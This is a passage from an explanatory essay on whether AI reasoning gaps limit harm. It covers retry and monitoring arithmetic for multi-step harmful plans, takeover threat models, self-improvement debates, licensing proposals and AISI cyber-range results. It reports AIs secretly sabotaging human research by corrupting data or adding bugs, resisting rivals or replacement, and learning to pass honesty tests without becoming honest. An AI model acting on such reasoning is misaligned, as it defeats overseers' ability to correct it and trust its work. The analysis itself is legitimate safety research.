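So the system succeeds at the whole task about 19% of the time, although it is very good at every step. Aguirre makes the same point with a shorter task. Even a system that is 97% reliable per step finishes 20 steps correctly only about half the time. People routinely complete tasks like that, so they are more reliable than they tend to think.

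The system is much more likely to succeed if it can start again. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − 0.19)¹⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

Now suppose that one of the steps falls in a reasoning gap, and the system gets it right only 1% of the time. The other 31 steps are as easy as before:

0.95³¹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
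|---|---|---|
| All 32 steps at 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 31 steps at 95%, one at 1% | 0.2% | 2% |

These probabilities are invented, and no real plan has such neat steps, but the difference between the rows does not depend on the exact figures. The system needs about 340 attempts for better than even odds with the gap, compared with four without it.

Retrying fixes random errors, because a system that slips on one attempt will probably get the same step right on the next. It does little for a systematic gap. Even the 2% in the table is too high for such a gap, because it assumes that each attempt has a fresh 1% chance of success. If the system instead either understands the step or doesn't, with a 1% chance that it does, more attempts can't raise its overall chance of success above 1%. A high average score can hide this difference, because a model that slips occasionally on any step and a model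 that always fails at the same 5% of steps could both score 95% on a large test.

The calculation seems to favour the view that gaps protect people, but the plan could still succeed if, for example, a human helper takes over the missing step. If the helper always gets it right, the chance of success on a single attempt rises from 0.2% back to about 20%. The helper doesn't need to be brilliant, since a reasoning gap is by definition something most people can handle. They may not even know what they are helping with. This is a small-scale version of the human-directed route from the previous section, and it means that a gap in the AI protects people only if nobody fills it.

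The system could also replace the impossible step with a detour. If the plan then has 40 ordinary steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it has about a 13% chance of working on one attempt. The longer plan is less reliable than the original but more than sixty times as likely to work as the plan with the gap. The result supports titotal's critics, provided that the system can identify its gaps and that a detour exists.

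Retries also require that the system can keep operating after it fails. If people detect the first failure and shut the system down, its chance of success stays at 19%, even if the plan has no gap. If they catch half of all failed attempts and each catch ends the campaign, its overall chance is about 32% instead of 88%. A system that can notice an error and repeat just that step does much better than one that has to start over. With one spare try at every step, the plan without a gap succeeds about 92% of the time.

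Monitoring is therefore most useful against a system whose errors are random, because that system gains the most from trying again. A gap in abilities protects best when the AI works alone and has no way around the gap. Neither helps much against an act that has to succeed only once, if someone is willing to accept a 19% chance of success.

### General intelligence as a threshold

Aguirre and titotal both treat ability as a matter of degree. Thane Ruthenis, in *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, treats general intelligence as a distinct property that a system either has or lacks. Its arrival would change the danger sharply. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want.)

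According to Ruthenis, a universally capable system must be able to model any new environment, including an abstract one such as a new branch of mathematics, and must have an algorithm that can plan with any such model. The first requirement draws on the concept of Turing-completeness from computer science. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A machine is either Turing-complete or not, and *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* infers from this that general intelligence is also all-or-nothing.

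A system could meet the first requirement and fail the second. It would understand a new situation accurately but be unable to act on that understanding, because its actions came from a separate mechanism formed in older situations. The network described earlier that computed sums correctly but didn't use them in its prediction had a small version of this problem.

Before the threshold, according to Ruthenis, a system can improve only with outside help, such as trial and error or a training program that scores its answers. After it, the system can invent a concept, use it to invent another and continue without outside feedback. A system below the threshold might be superhuman at hacking, but it couldn't respond effectively once defenders did something its learned behavior didn't cover. This is the strongest of the three reasons to think that narrow AI can't outlast human opposition, but also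 the least comforting, because the protection could disappear all at once. Ruthenis thinks people would have to solve alignment on the first try or die.

The evidence for such a threshold comes mostly from comparing humans with other animals. People can understand why an octopus or a crow does what it does, even when its specialised skills are better than ours. Ruthenis argues that if there were only special-purpose abilities, we should expect some animals to succeed by methods we could never follow, and parts of nature to be permanently beyond our understanding. So far we haven't found any such parts. This shows that human thought is very broad, but not that there is a sharp line between broad and narrow, because many species seem more or less intelligent than others, and a gradual scale with humans at the top would produce much the same observations.

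A critic of this view accepts that universality may be all-or-nothing but denies that danger must jump when a system acquires it. The underlying abilities could improve smoothly until they pass the threshold, as water warms steadily before it boils. AI is already speeding up AI research, and it isn't obvious why the feedback loop that begins with universality should be so much stronger than the existing one. Most humans can't take over the world despite having general intelligence, so a newly general AI might also be weak enough to study.

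Ruthenis answers that people might not recognise a weak general intelligence. From its behaviour alone, it would look like a very capable system without general intelligence, so its developers would keep training it until it was far beyond them. A natural test would be to train a model only on what people knew up to some date and see if it could make later discoveries. But if the test covers only a short period after that date, the model may succeed by combining two known ideas that no single scientist happened to know. If it covers a period as long as 1940 to 2020, only a genius could pass, and an AI that could do so would already be dangerous. The critic suggested removing a whole field from the training data instead, such as the theory of how hard problems are for computers, and asking the model to reinvent it. That seems a better test, though somebody would have to find and delete every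 trace of the field.

Ruthenis and titotal also disagree about how much an AI could discover without experiments. Ruthenis cites protein folding, where a narrow AI found better methods in existing data that people had failed to exploit. If the same is true of physics, engineering or psychological manipulation, as it might be, an AI could advance quickly in those fields just by thinking. But AlphaFold learned from many protein structures that scientists had already measured. Its success shows that a good learner can get more out of existing experiments, but it is weak evidence about fields where nobody has done the experiments yet.

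If progress is gradual, people may have several years with AIs of roughly human ability before stronger ones arrive. One critic of sudden-jump stories estimated that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Pessimists reply that even slow progress eventually produces the first system that could take over, and lessons from weaker systems might not apply to it. The critic answers that things that work in one setting usually work in another, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of setting is dangerous only if it affects something the safety measures depend on, as it would if an AI had been waiting for its chance to take over.

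### Permitting narrow tools and barring the combination

Aguirre would let people build tools that lack at least one of his three properties, but make it very hard to build systems that have all three. He proposes to do this with limits on computing power, legal liability and licences.

He suggests capping the number of arithmetic operations developers can use at 10²⁷ for training a model, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote, and 10²⁰ per second for running one. Governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make advanced AI chips.

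For systems that combine the three properties, he wants strict liability, which means that developers answer for any harm even if nobody can prove that they were careless. Executives could face personal and sometimes criminal penalties for gross negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour", under which the ordinary rules apply and a victim has to prove fault. The licences come in five tiers:

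| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
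| RT-4 | Over either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The ban in the last row would stand until countries agreed to lift it. The row above it is not formally a ban, but it requires guarantees that Aguirre believes nobody yet knows how to give, and he hopes the threat of liability will stop companies from trying.

Misuse is the hardest test for this policy. A system that was superb at designing viruses but could do nothing else would be strong in only one property, so it would belong in RT-1 and its developer would need no permission to train it. Because it was narrow and passive, it would also qualify for a safe harbour. It would probably fall below the computing caps as well. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or about one five-millionth of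 the cap. The policy's ordinary rules would barely restrict the system, even though a malicious biologist could supply the autonomy and generality it lacked.

Aguirre anticipates this in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He notes that an earlier American executive order partly took this approach to biological models. The exception is sensible, but it changes the basis of the policy. The virology system moves up because its subject is dangerous, which regulators could not learn by counting its properties. They would need an up-to-date list of dangerous subjects as well as a test for AGI.

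The broader defence, as with the planning zombie, is that governments already know how to deal with human misuse. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to stop AI from helping a would-be poisoner, as long as someone responsible controls access. He would restrict the public release of dangerous models, as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Defenders can add that people would still be in charge after a disaster caused by a tool and would have a chance to recover and change the rules, which they might not have after losing control to a superintelligence.

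This is a good reason to give the combination the strictest rules, but a much weaker reason to be relaxed about narrow tools, since an engineered pandemic could kill people even if humans remain in control. Liability is not an adequate safeguard, because no developer could pay for millions of deaths, and Aguirre himself says that it is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. Controlled access may provide only temporary protection. Aguirre expects any AI capability to spread eventually, because it is useful software, and admits that society does not yet have strong enough defences for when it does.

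The policy is also harder to apply to an uneven general-purpose model than to a narrow AI that designs viruses. Aguirre suggests that a developer with limited computing power might use half of it for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general intelligence. He offers this as an example of a useful system between narrow and fully general AI. But such a system has fewer weaknesses for its opponents to exploit, and whether it remains a tool depends largely on how easily someone could make it act on its own.

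## The dispute over whether AI can train away its own weaknesses

An AI's reasoning gaps protect people only while they last. At present, developers decide which gaps to close when they choose what to train a model on. An AI good enough at AI research could make those choices itself and might use that one skill to acquire the skills it lacks, so that a system that began with serious weaknesses could end up with very few.

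### Good's machine and Shulman's weaker one

The idea that machines could improve machines is older than modern AI. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which could not play draughts. He thought engineers who managed that could spend more money to build a machine with the potential of a baby, and then one with the potential of a baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

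Good gave his better-known version three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't help decide whether an AI with gaps could improve itself, because his machine has none by definition.

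Carl Shulman dropped that requirement in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman argued that an intelligence explosion has to start with something weaker than human-level AI, because it would already be well under way by the time there were millions of AIs as good as people at everything. It would start when AI contributed about as much to AI research as people do, "even with its weaknesses". For example, if AI help raised researchers' productivity by 50% or 100%, software efficiency might double in four months instead of eight. The better software would then help more with the next improvement.

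Research usually gets harder as a field advances, which could cancel the benefit. To test this, Shulman looked at the history of computer chips. Over one period, the computing power that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, while the research workforce grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So each doubling of the workforce came with nearly five doublings of computing power. If AIs running on those chips did the research, each doubling of computing power would also double the workforce. That is far more than the growing difficulty required, so each doubling could arrive sooner than the one before.

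Shulman expected software to improve first, because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only with chips that factories have yet to make. He added that if research needs some other input that grows more slowly, that input becomes the bottleneck.

The dispute is now about training data, which Shulman thought AI could make for itself. He compared this to schools, which teach things in a sensible order and set tests rather than having students open library books at random pages. An AI could do the same for its successors by working out which programming problems current models often fail, writing enormous numbers of them with tests attached, and letting a computer check the answers. AlphaZero had a simple curriculum of this kind because it always played an opponent of exactly its own strength. This helped it learn, since a player who always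 wins or always loses can't tell from the results which moves were good.

Patel objected that research gives slower feedback than programming puzzles, since testing one idea might take a $10 million training run. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive. He expected AI to develop research skill on small networks and small problems, then generalise. Even his account of AI research therefore depends on transfer, the main subject of the later dispute.

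### How one skill could lead to the rest

The current form of the argument concerns an uneven general-purpose model that does AI research very well and many other things badly. A specialised system such as AlphaFold could not start the process, because it can't examine its own failures or write a lesson about them. For a model that can, the repair would go roughly like this:

1. Copies of the model search records of its work for a kind of task that it keeps failing.
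2. They spend a long time producing good solutions to such tasks, and train the next version to imitate them.
3. They write tests and marking schemes, so that a program can score new attempts.
4. They build training environments, which are simulated settings where a model can attempt tasks over and over and receive a score each time.
5. They train the next version in those environments, check if the failures have stopped, and choose another weakness.

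Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes most of these steps for an AI that is weak at some part of AI research. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) The steps are plausible because a model that thinks for longer can produce better work than it usually does, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experiments are needed to show how much an AI can repair its weaknesses with training it creates itself.

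This procedure suits AI research unusually well because the company does that research itself. It can see where the AI goes wrong, and its experts can help until the AI overtakes them. It has no such access to surgery or diplomacy. An AI that does AI research could still become general if it invented a better way of learning that let its successors pick up surgery or diplomacy from little data. Forethought relies mainly on this possibility, rather than on the AI patching every gap one at a time.

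### Forethought's case

Forethought divides future progress into three phases. AI systems learn to do AI research, they improve AI software rapidly inside a data centre (the software intelligence explosion), and they then learn the jobs of the wider economy. A shortage of data could delay any phase, and the shortage could be of three kinds:

- **Quantity:** The developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
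- **Quality:** The developer needs better examples of skills that its data already covers, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** The developer has no examples of a skill at all. It may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, but no record of anyone building one.

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to matter much during the explosion. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But some software improvements work better in models that use more computing power and data. Forethought concedes that if a large share of past progress came from such improvements, this could prevent the explosion altogether. It classifies that obstacle as a shortage of computing power rather than data, but an AI's weaknesses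 would last just as long under either label.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once an AI is better than every expert, it has nobody left to copy. It would have to think for a long time to produce demonstrations better than any it has seen, or set itself problems that it can check but not yet solve. Forethought expects these methods to work, but more slowly than copying people.

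The AI's own success causes the coverage problem. Forethought says the explosion starts when a company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. At that point, the AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the people, but much worse at learning from a few examples. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. They understand current AI methods because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about those methods.

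When an AI has just invented a method, nobody else will have written about it. Adding the AI's own description to the training data would not be enough, because the model learns poorly from a single source. The AI would need to write many varied texts about the method, and models often learn less well from machine-written text than from human writing. For a while, an AI could be worse than people at using the methods it discovered, even if it matched them at using older ones. Forethought calls the work needed to fix this a "paradigm tax". An AI that improves AI could therefore create new gaps in its own abilities.

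Forethought argues that these data problems would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so the later step is still much faster. This conclusion depends on the slowdown not growing too much from one step to the next, but in this example the later step would have to take six times as long as originally expected before progress stopped accelerating. A bigger weakness is that the example's figures are invented and already include the acceleration that a sceptic doubts.

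The last phase depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero method can master either game. The network design behind today's language models was originally for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved to make people better at hunting, yet people use it to study string theory. So an AI that does AI research wouldn't need skills that transfer to medicine or law if it could invent a learning method that works in those fields.

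All of this begins after AI has matched human researchers, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay that. Companies have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers choose which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly, companies may have to create data for most parts of AI research by recording researchers' screens or building many training environments. The essay is therefore weak evidence about when an AI could start to train away its own weaknesses.

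Forethought's essay argues that AI could start an intelligence explosion before all its gaps had closed. Either people would keep doing the parts of AI research with little data, or the AI would get through them with constant checking and a great deal of extra thinking. One reader doubted this, arguing that research taste has to keep up with a changing field and so requires learning from few examples. If the reader is right, the AI would need something close to human sample efficiency before the explosion began, although the explosion is supposed to produce that efficiency.

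### Reed's case

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An AI improving itself in an isolated data centre could keep raising its test scores while hardly getting better at the work the tests were meant to represent.

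Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they have a chance to practise, which is why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If progress comes from fixing one failure at a time, Reed sees no reason for the unevenness to end when AI takes over the research.

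The slow pace of patching doesn't settle the dispute, because thousands of AI copies could do the engineers' work in parallel. The copies would still need real problems to put into the environments, and Reed thinks companies mostly don't have them. The internet has plenty of writing about how to do things, but few records of people doing them. He compares training on this writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion and still play it poorly, because its training rewarded good-sounding advice rather than winning.

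Coding is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach its current level at coding. He thinks AI is in that position now for most other tasks. Better sample efficiency cannot help an AI learn from data that nobody has recorded.

An AI could try to fill the gap with simulated tasks, but it would also have to judge its own performance on them. Reed reports that on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. That is a large error in a field where checking is comparatively easy. An AI that wrote a test of skill at winning elections would have much less evidence for judging performance, so its successor might get full marks and still be bad at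 winning real elections.

Reed's most speculative claim, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no simulation, however intelligent whoever designed it, could show whether a new product is any good. That depends on what millions of people choose once they can buy it, and those choices don't exist beforehand. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could leave a data centre already superhuman at business, but a weaker reason to expect it to be incompetent, because human founders also start without this information and some succeed.

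Reed warns readers that he makes "bombastic claims" and describes his view of what data the companies hold as partly a guess. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will take slow and expensive work in the real economy.

### Where the two sides part

Forethought and Reed agree about a good deal. They both say that the skills of trained networks transfer poorly at present, and that AI will need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the two camps disagree less about whether AI will transform the world than about when. One side expects the transformation to start within months of AI automating its own research, while the other thinks the necessary breakthroughs could take five years, 20 years or longer. The difference comes from three narrower disagreements:

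| | Forethought | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | AI can develop one on digital tasks and expect it to work on very different ones | AI can't tell which algorithm is better without a varied set of real problems |
| Simulation | Varied digital tasks, with a few real ones as a check, are enough to develop the algorithm | Simulations omit facts that appear only when people respond |
| Real-world data | Companies could gather enough within months | Companies will get it only through slow, widespread use of AI |

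Forethought suggests a procedure for finding better learning algorithms. AI researchers would develop a method on mathematics and code, then test it on digital tasks that are as different as possible, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They would repeat this until a method learned all of them quickly. Forethought argues that evolution produced brains that can learn algebra without selecting for that ability, so researchers who aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it should do better. Reed replies that evolution worked on a diverse set of real problems. They therefore disagree about whether the problems a computer can set and check are varied enough to select for a general learning method.

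Forethought's examples don't settle the dispute. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear result. A network design that works for text may also work for images, but engineers still have to train it on a great many images. These cases show that a learning method can be useful in many fields if it has plenty of data in each. To close its gaps quickly, an AI would need a method that works in many fields with little data. Human brains learn this way, so such a method is possible, but that doesn't show that an AI could find one in a year.

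Forethought suggests that researchers could get there by improving the training algorithms, helping models learn on the job without retraining, having them practise on artificial data based on a few real examples, or searching for something entirely new. It admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. Reed suspects that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes separating the effects of data and algorithms, which would test a claim that matters to both sides.

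Reed's example for simulation is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless within minutes of the start, partly because he rarely plays. An AI could play the game against itself millions of times and would learn the rules far better than he has. But it would not learn how his particular friends bargain and break promises, which is the kind of knowledge he thinks simulations will always lack.

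Transformer describes a related catch-22: current models need realistic data about messy real-world settings to understand them, but can't create that data until they understand those settings better. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows how little data a good learner needs. Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars, and progress on self-driving took decades because a car can't safely practise by crashing.

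Simulations are hard to make even for some digital tasks. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that his work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, depends on a few people who are very good at such attacks. He said rushing the work would "just produce slop". This is evidence that developers can't yet hand the job to a model, but it is weaker evidence that an AI already better than those experts couldn't do it.

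Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in that job. Reed doubts that the recordings would be enough. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect to need months of footage and would expect the first attempt to learn from it to fail. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

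Firms might also refuse to hand over their data. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which separate companies supply bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the profit rises to $5, but the company that refused takes $4 of it because it is indispensable. Each company would therefore rather be the one that refuses, so the deal may collapse even though it would benefit everyone. Forethought thinks high prices, competition and contracts that keep each firm's data separate will usually overcome this problem. It guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

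That guess depends at least as much on managers, unions and courts as on algorithms. Reed is more persuasive here, because the 300 years of recordings would require the whole world to cooperate. But the barrier he describes protects people mainly from an AI that improves in isolation. AI companies already sell their models to customers in many industries, and every customer that shares data weakens that barrier.

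The barrier is also much lower for some dangerous skills. Hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked, so Reed's exception for coding should apply to much of it. Forethought expects companies to train models on cyber tasks anyway, because the skill transfers to AI research. If Reed is right, an AI could keep misjudging politicians and negotiators long after it had fixed its weaknesses at hacking. Those misjudgments would make it less likely to take over a country but would do little to stop a person from using it for a cyberattack.

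### Whether an AI would avoid improving itself

An AI that could improve itself might have a reason not to. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. People worry that a more capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with theirs. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI has the same reason to worry about its successor. He notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here for how the system would act.

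Suppose an AI receives a reward for every paperclip it makes. It learns to make them by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The original designers would consider the successor an improvement, but to the first AI it is a stronger rival that uses up metal on the wrong thing. The first AI would run the same risk if it retrained itself, because its goals could change as it learned. Even an exact copy could compete with it if each wanted to bend as much metal as possible itself.

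Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making sure that its successor shares its goals. Salib thinks it would recognise the risk first, because most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI may be dangerous, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody knows how to guarantee an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that, if the AIs had any say, progress would pause at roughly human level until they could make sure that their successors shared their goals.

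An AI too limited to see the risk would have no such reason to stop. Salib expects that it would improve itself until it could recognise the danger, then pause. He thinks this case is unlikely, because an AI that improves itself deliberately must understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, which is most of what it needs to see the risk.

This reasoning is less convincing for an uneven general-purpose model. Salib assumes that general-purpose systems mostly solve easier problems before harder ones, but uneven models often fail at things that people find easy. A model could learn to design training runs by practising on thousands of them, without considering its own values. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain why an AI should worry about a better AI, but a model that can explain this argument might never apply it to its own work.

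The AI may not need a motive, because a developer can tell it to fix its successor's weaknesses. The model then only has to do the research. Salib accepts in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their situation to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He leaves it out of his argument because he is concerned with AIs that act on their own goals. His argument is therefore least reassuring about systems that are good at research but have the largest gaps in self-understanding.

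A limited AI that repaired its own weaknesses might repair this one too. If Salib is right, it would then stop improving itself, and its other weaknesses could remain for a long time. It might still be dangerous. Salib suggests that AIs worried about being replaced could secretly sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This might take considerable skill at deception.

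### Whose standards decide what is a flaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, think that an AI able to improve itself probably would. In an online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they argue that it would fix whatever it considered a flaw by its existing standards. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder, and may only become more dangerous. An AI that doesn't care about people probably wouldn't consider that a flaw, so it would have no reason to change.

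Self-repair could also remove traits that people wanted to keep. If developers managed to give an AI something like human curiosity, the AI might, on reflection, replace it with a more efficient calculation of how useful each new fact would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could undo all its developers' progress towards humane goals in an afternoon.

Their argument implies that an AI would be more likely to fix weaknesses in its skills than weaknesses in its values. Poor planning gets in the way of almost any goal, so an AI that noticed it would usually have a reason to fix it, but it would have a reason to fix its indifference to human life only if it already wanted to protect people. An AI that chose which weaknesses to fix could therefore close the gaps in its reasoning and become harder to stop, while keeping the indifference that made it dangerous.

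The same argument suggests that some reasoning gaps would survive, because an AI that was certain of a false belief, such as titotal's example of a flat Earth, would not count it as a flaw.

If Anyone Builds It is mostly concerned with a future AI that can change itself freely, which its supplement says today's systems cannot do. Until an AI can, developers can test each new version for honesty and restraint as well as skill, and refuse to use one that fails. But Reed's problem with tests applies here too. If an AI writes the training material and its developers judge the result by a fixed set of tests, the next version may learn to pass the tests without becoming any more honest.

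## Cyberattacks: what systems with reasoning gaps have done

Hacking provides the most evidence on whether reasoning gaps stop an AI from doing serious harm. Government testers have let language models attack simulated company networks, and models have also broken into real ones. All of these were general-purpose models with uneven abilities.

### One model, two scores

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The same model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, the second-best result of any model at the time.

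*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes each game as a series of levels on a grid of coloured squares. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then combine them on later levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. For each level the model finishes, the foundation divides a human baseline *h* by the number of actions *a* the model took, then squares the result:

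S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth a fifteenth of the game's score and the last a third. The final score is the average over all the games, which numbered 55 in the set used for Opus 4.6.

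Opus 4.6 would have scored about 0.50% by finishing only the easy first level of all 55 games with 3.7 times the baseline number of actions, or by finishing the first level of just four games as efficiently as a person. The score therefore doesn't mean that it solved one puzzle in 200. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so finishing a whole game earns at least about 4% for that game. Opus 4.6 can't have finished more than about seven games, which rules out real competence.

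The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished every level of each game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept only the games that met this standard. Six or more people solved many of the games, but most testers may have failed some of the others. If so, Opus 4.6's failure on those games would not count as a reasoning gap.

The conditions of the two tests differed too. On ARC-AGI-3, the model had no tools, had to discover the goal and lost credit for every wasted action. In the simulated attack, it was given the goal and got full credit for a step however long it took. Part of the gap in scores therefore comes from how the tests were marked.

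Researchers disagree about what Opus 4.6 was missing. In a variant of one game, it scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that people write around a model to manage its memory and tools. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concludes that the model could see the grid well enough, and that the people who wrote the harness supplied the missing strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on these games depends on perception rather than planning. If that is right, the low score is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, and the weakness would matter less in hacking, where most information arrives as text. The harness result also shows that people can sometimes fill a gap in advance by writing software, rather than helping the model as it works.

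### Three simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, created the simulated attack. It builds "cyber ranges", practice networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports results for a range called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

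A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the computers that control physical equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, adds results for this range and for a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The third and hardest range is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of the two earlier ranges planted weaknesses for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) says that the new range has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

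| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
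| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Opus 4.6 never took over the network, so its result alone doesn't show that a model can complete an attack despite its gaps. An attacker may also get much less than half the value from completing half the steps. But Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April and reached the end three times, so no step was impossible for it. The attack has as many steps as the invented plan that could fail because of one impossible step.

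The April version of Mythos Preview failed every attempt at the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the attempts did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts. A weakness that makes a model fail every attempt may therefore protect people only until the model's next update.

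Even within hacking, models' abilities are still somewhat uneven. AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained tasks, which it measures by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly. Six tasks are also too few to show how reliable the models would be on other long ones.

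### What the tests left out

The two earlier ranges were much easier targets than a well-run company. They had no security staff and lacked defensive software that real networks often have. Models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and AISI had already given them access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies under these conditions, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

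The results from Zero Energy partly resolve that doubt. Given only an objective, the models reached it by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, an attacker with access to such a model could afford many failed runs.

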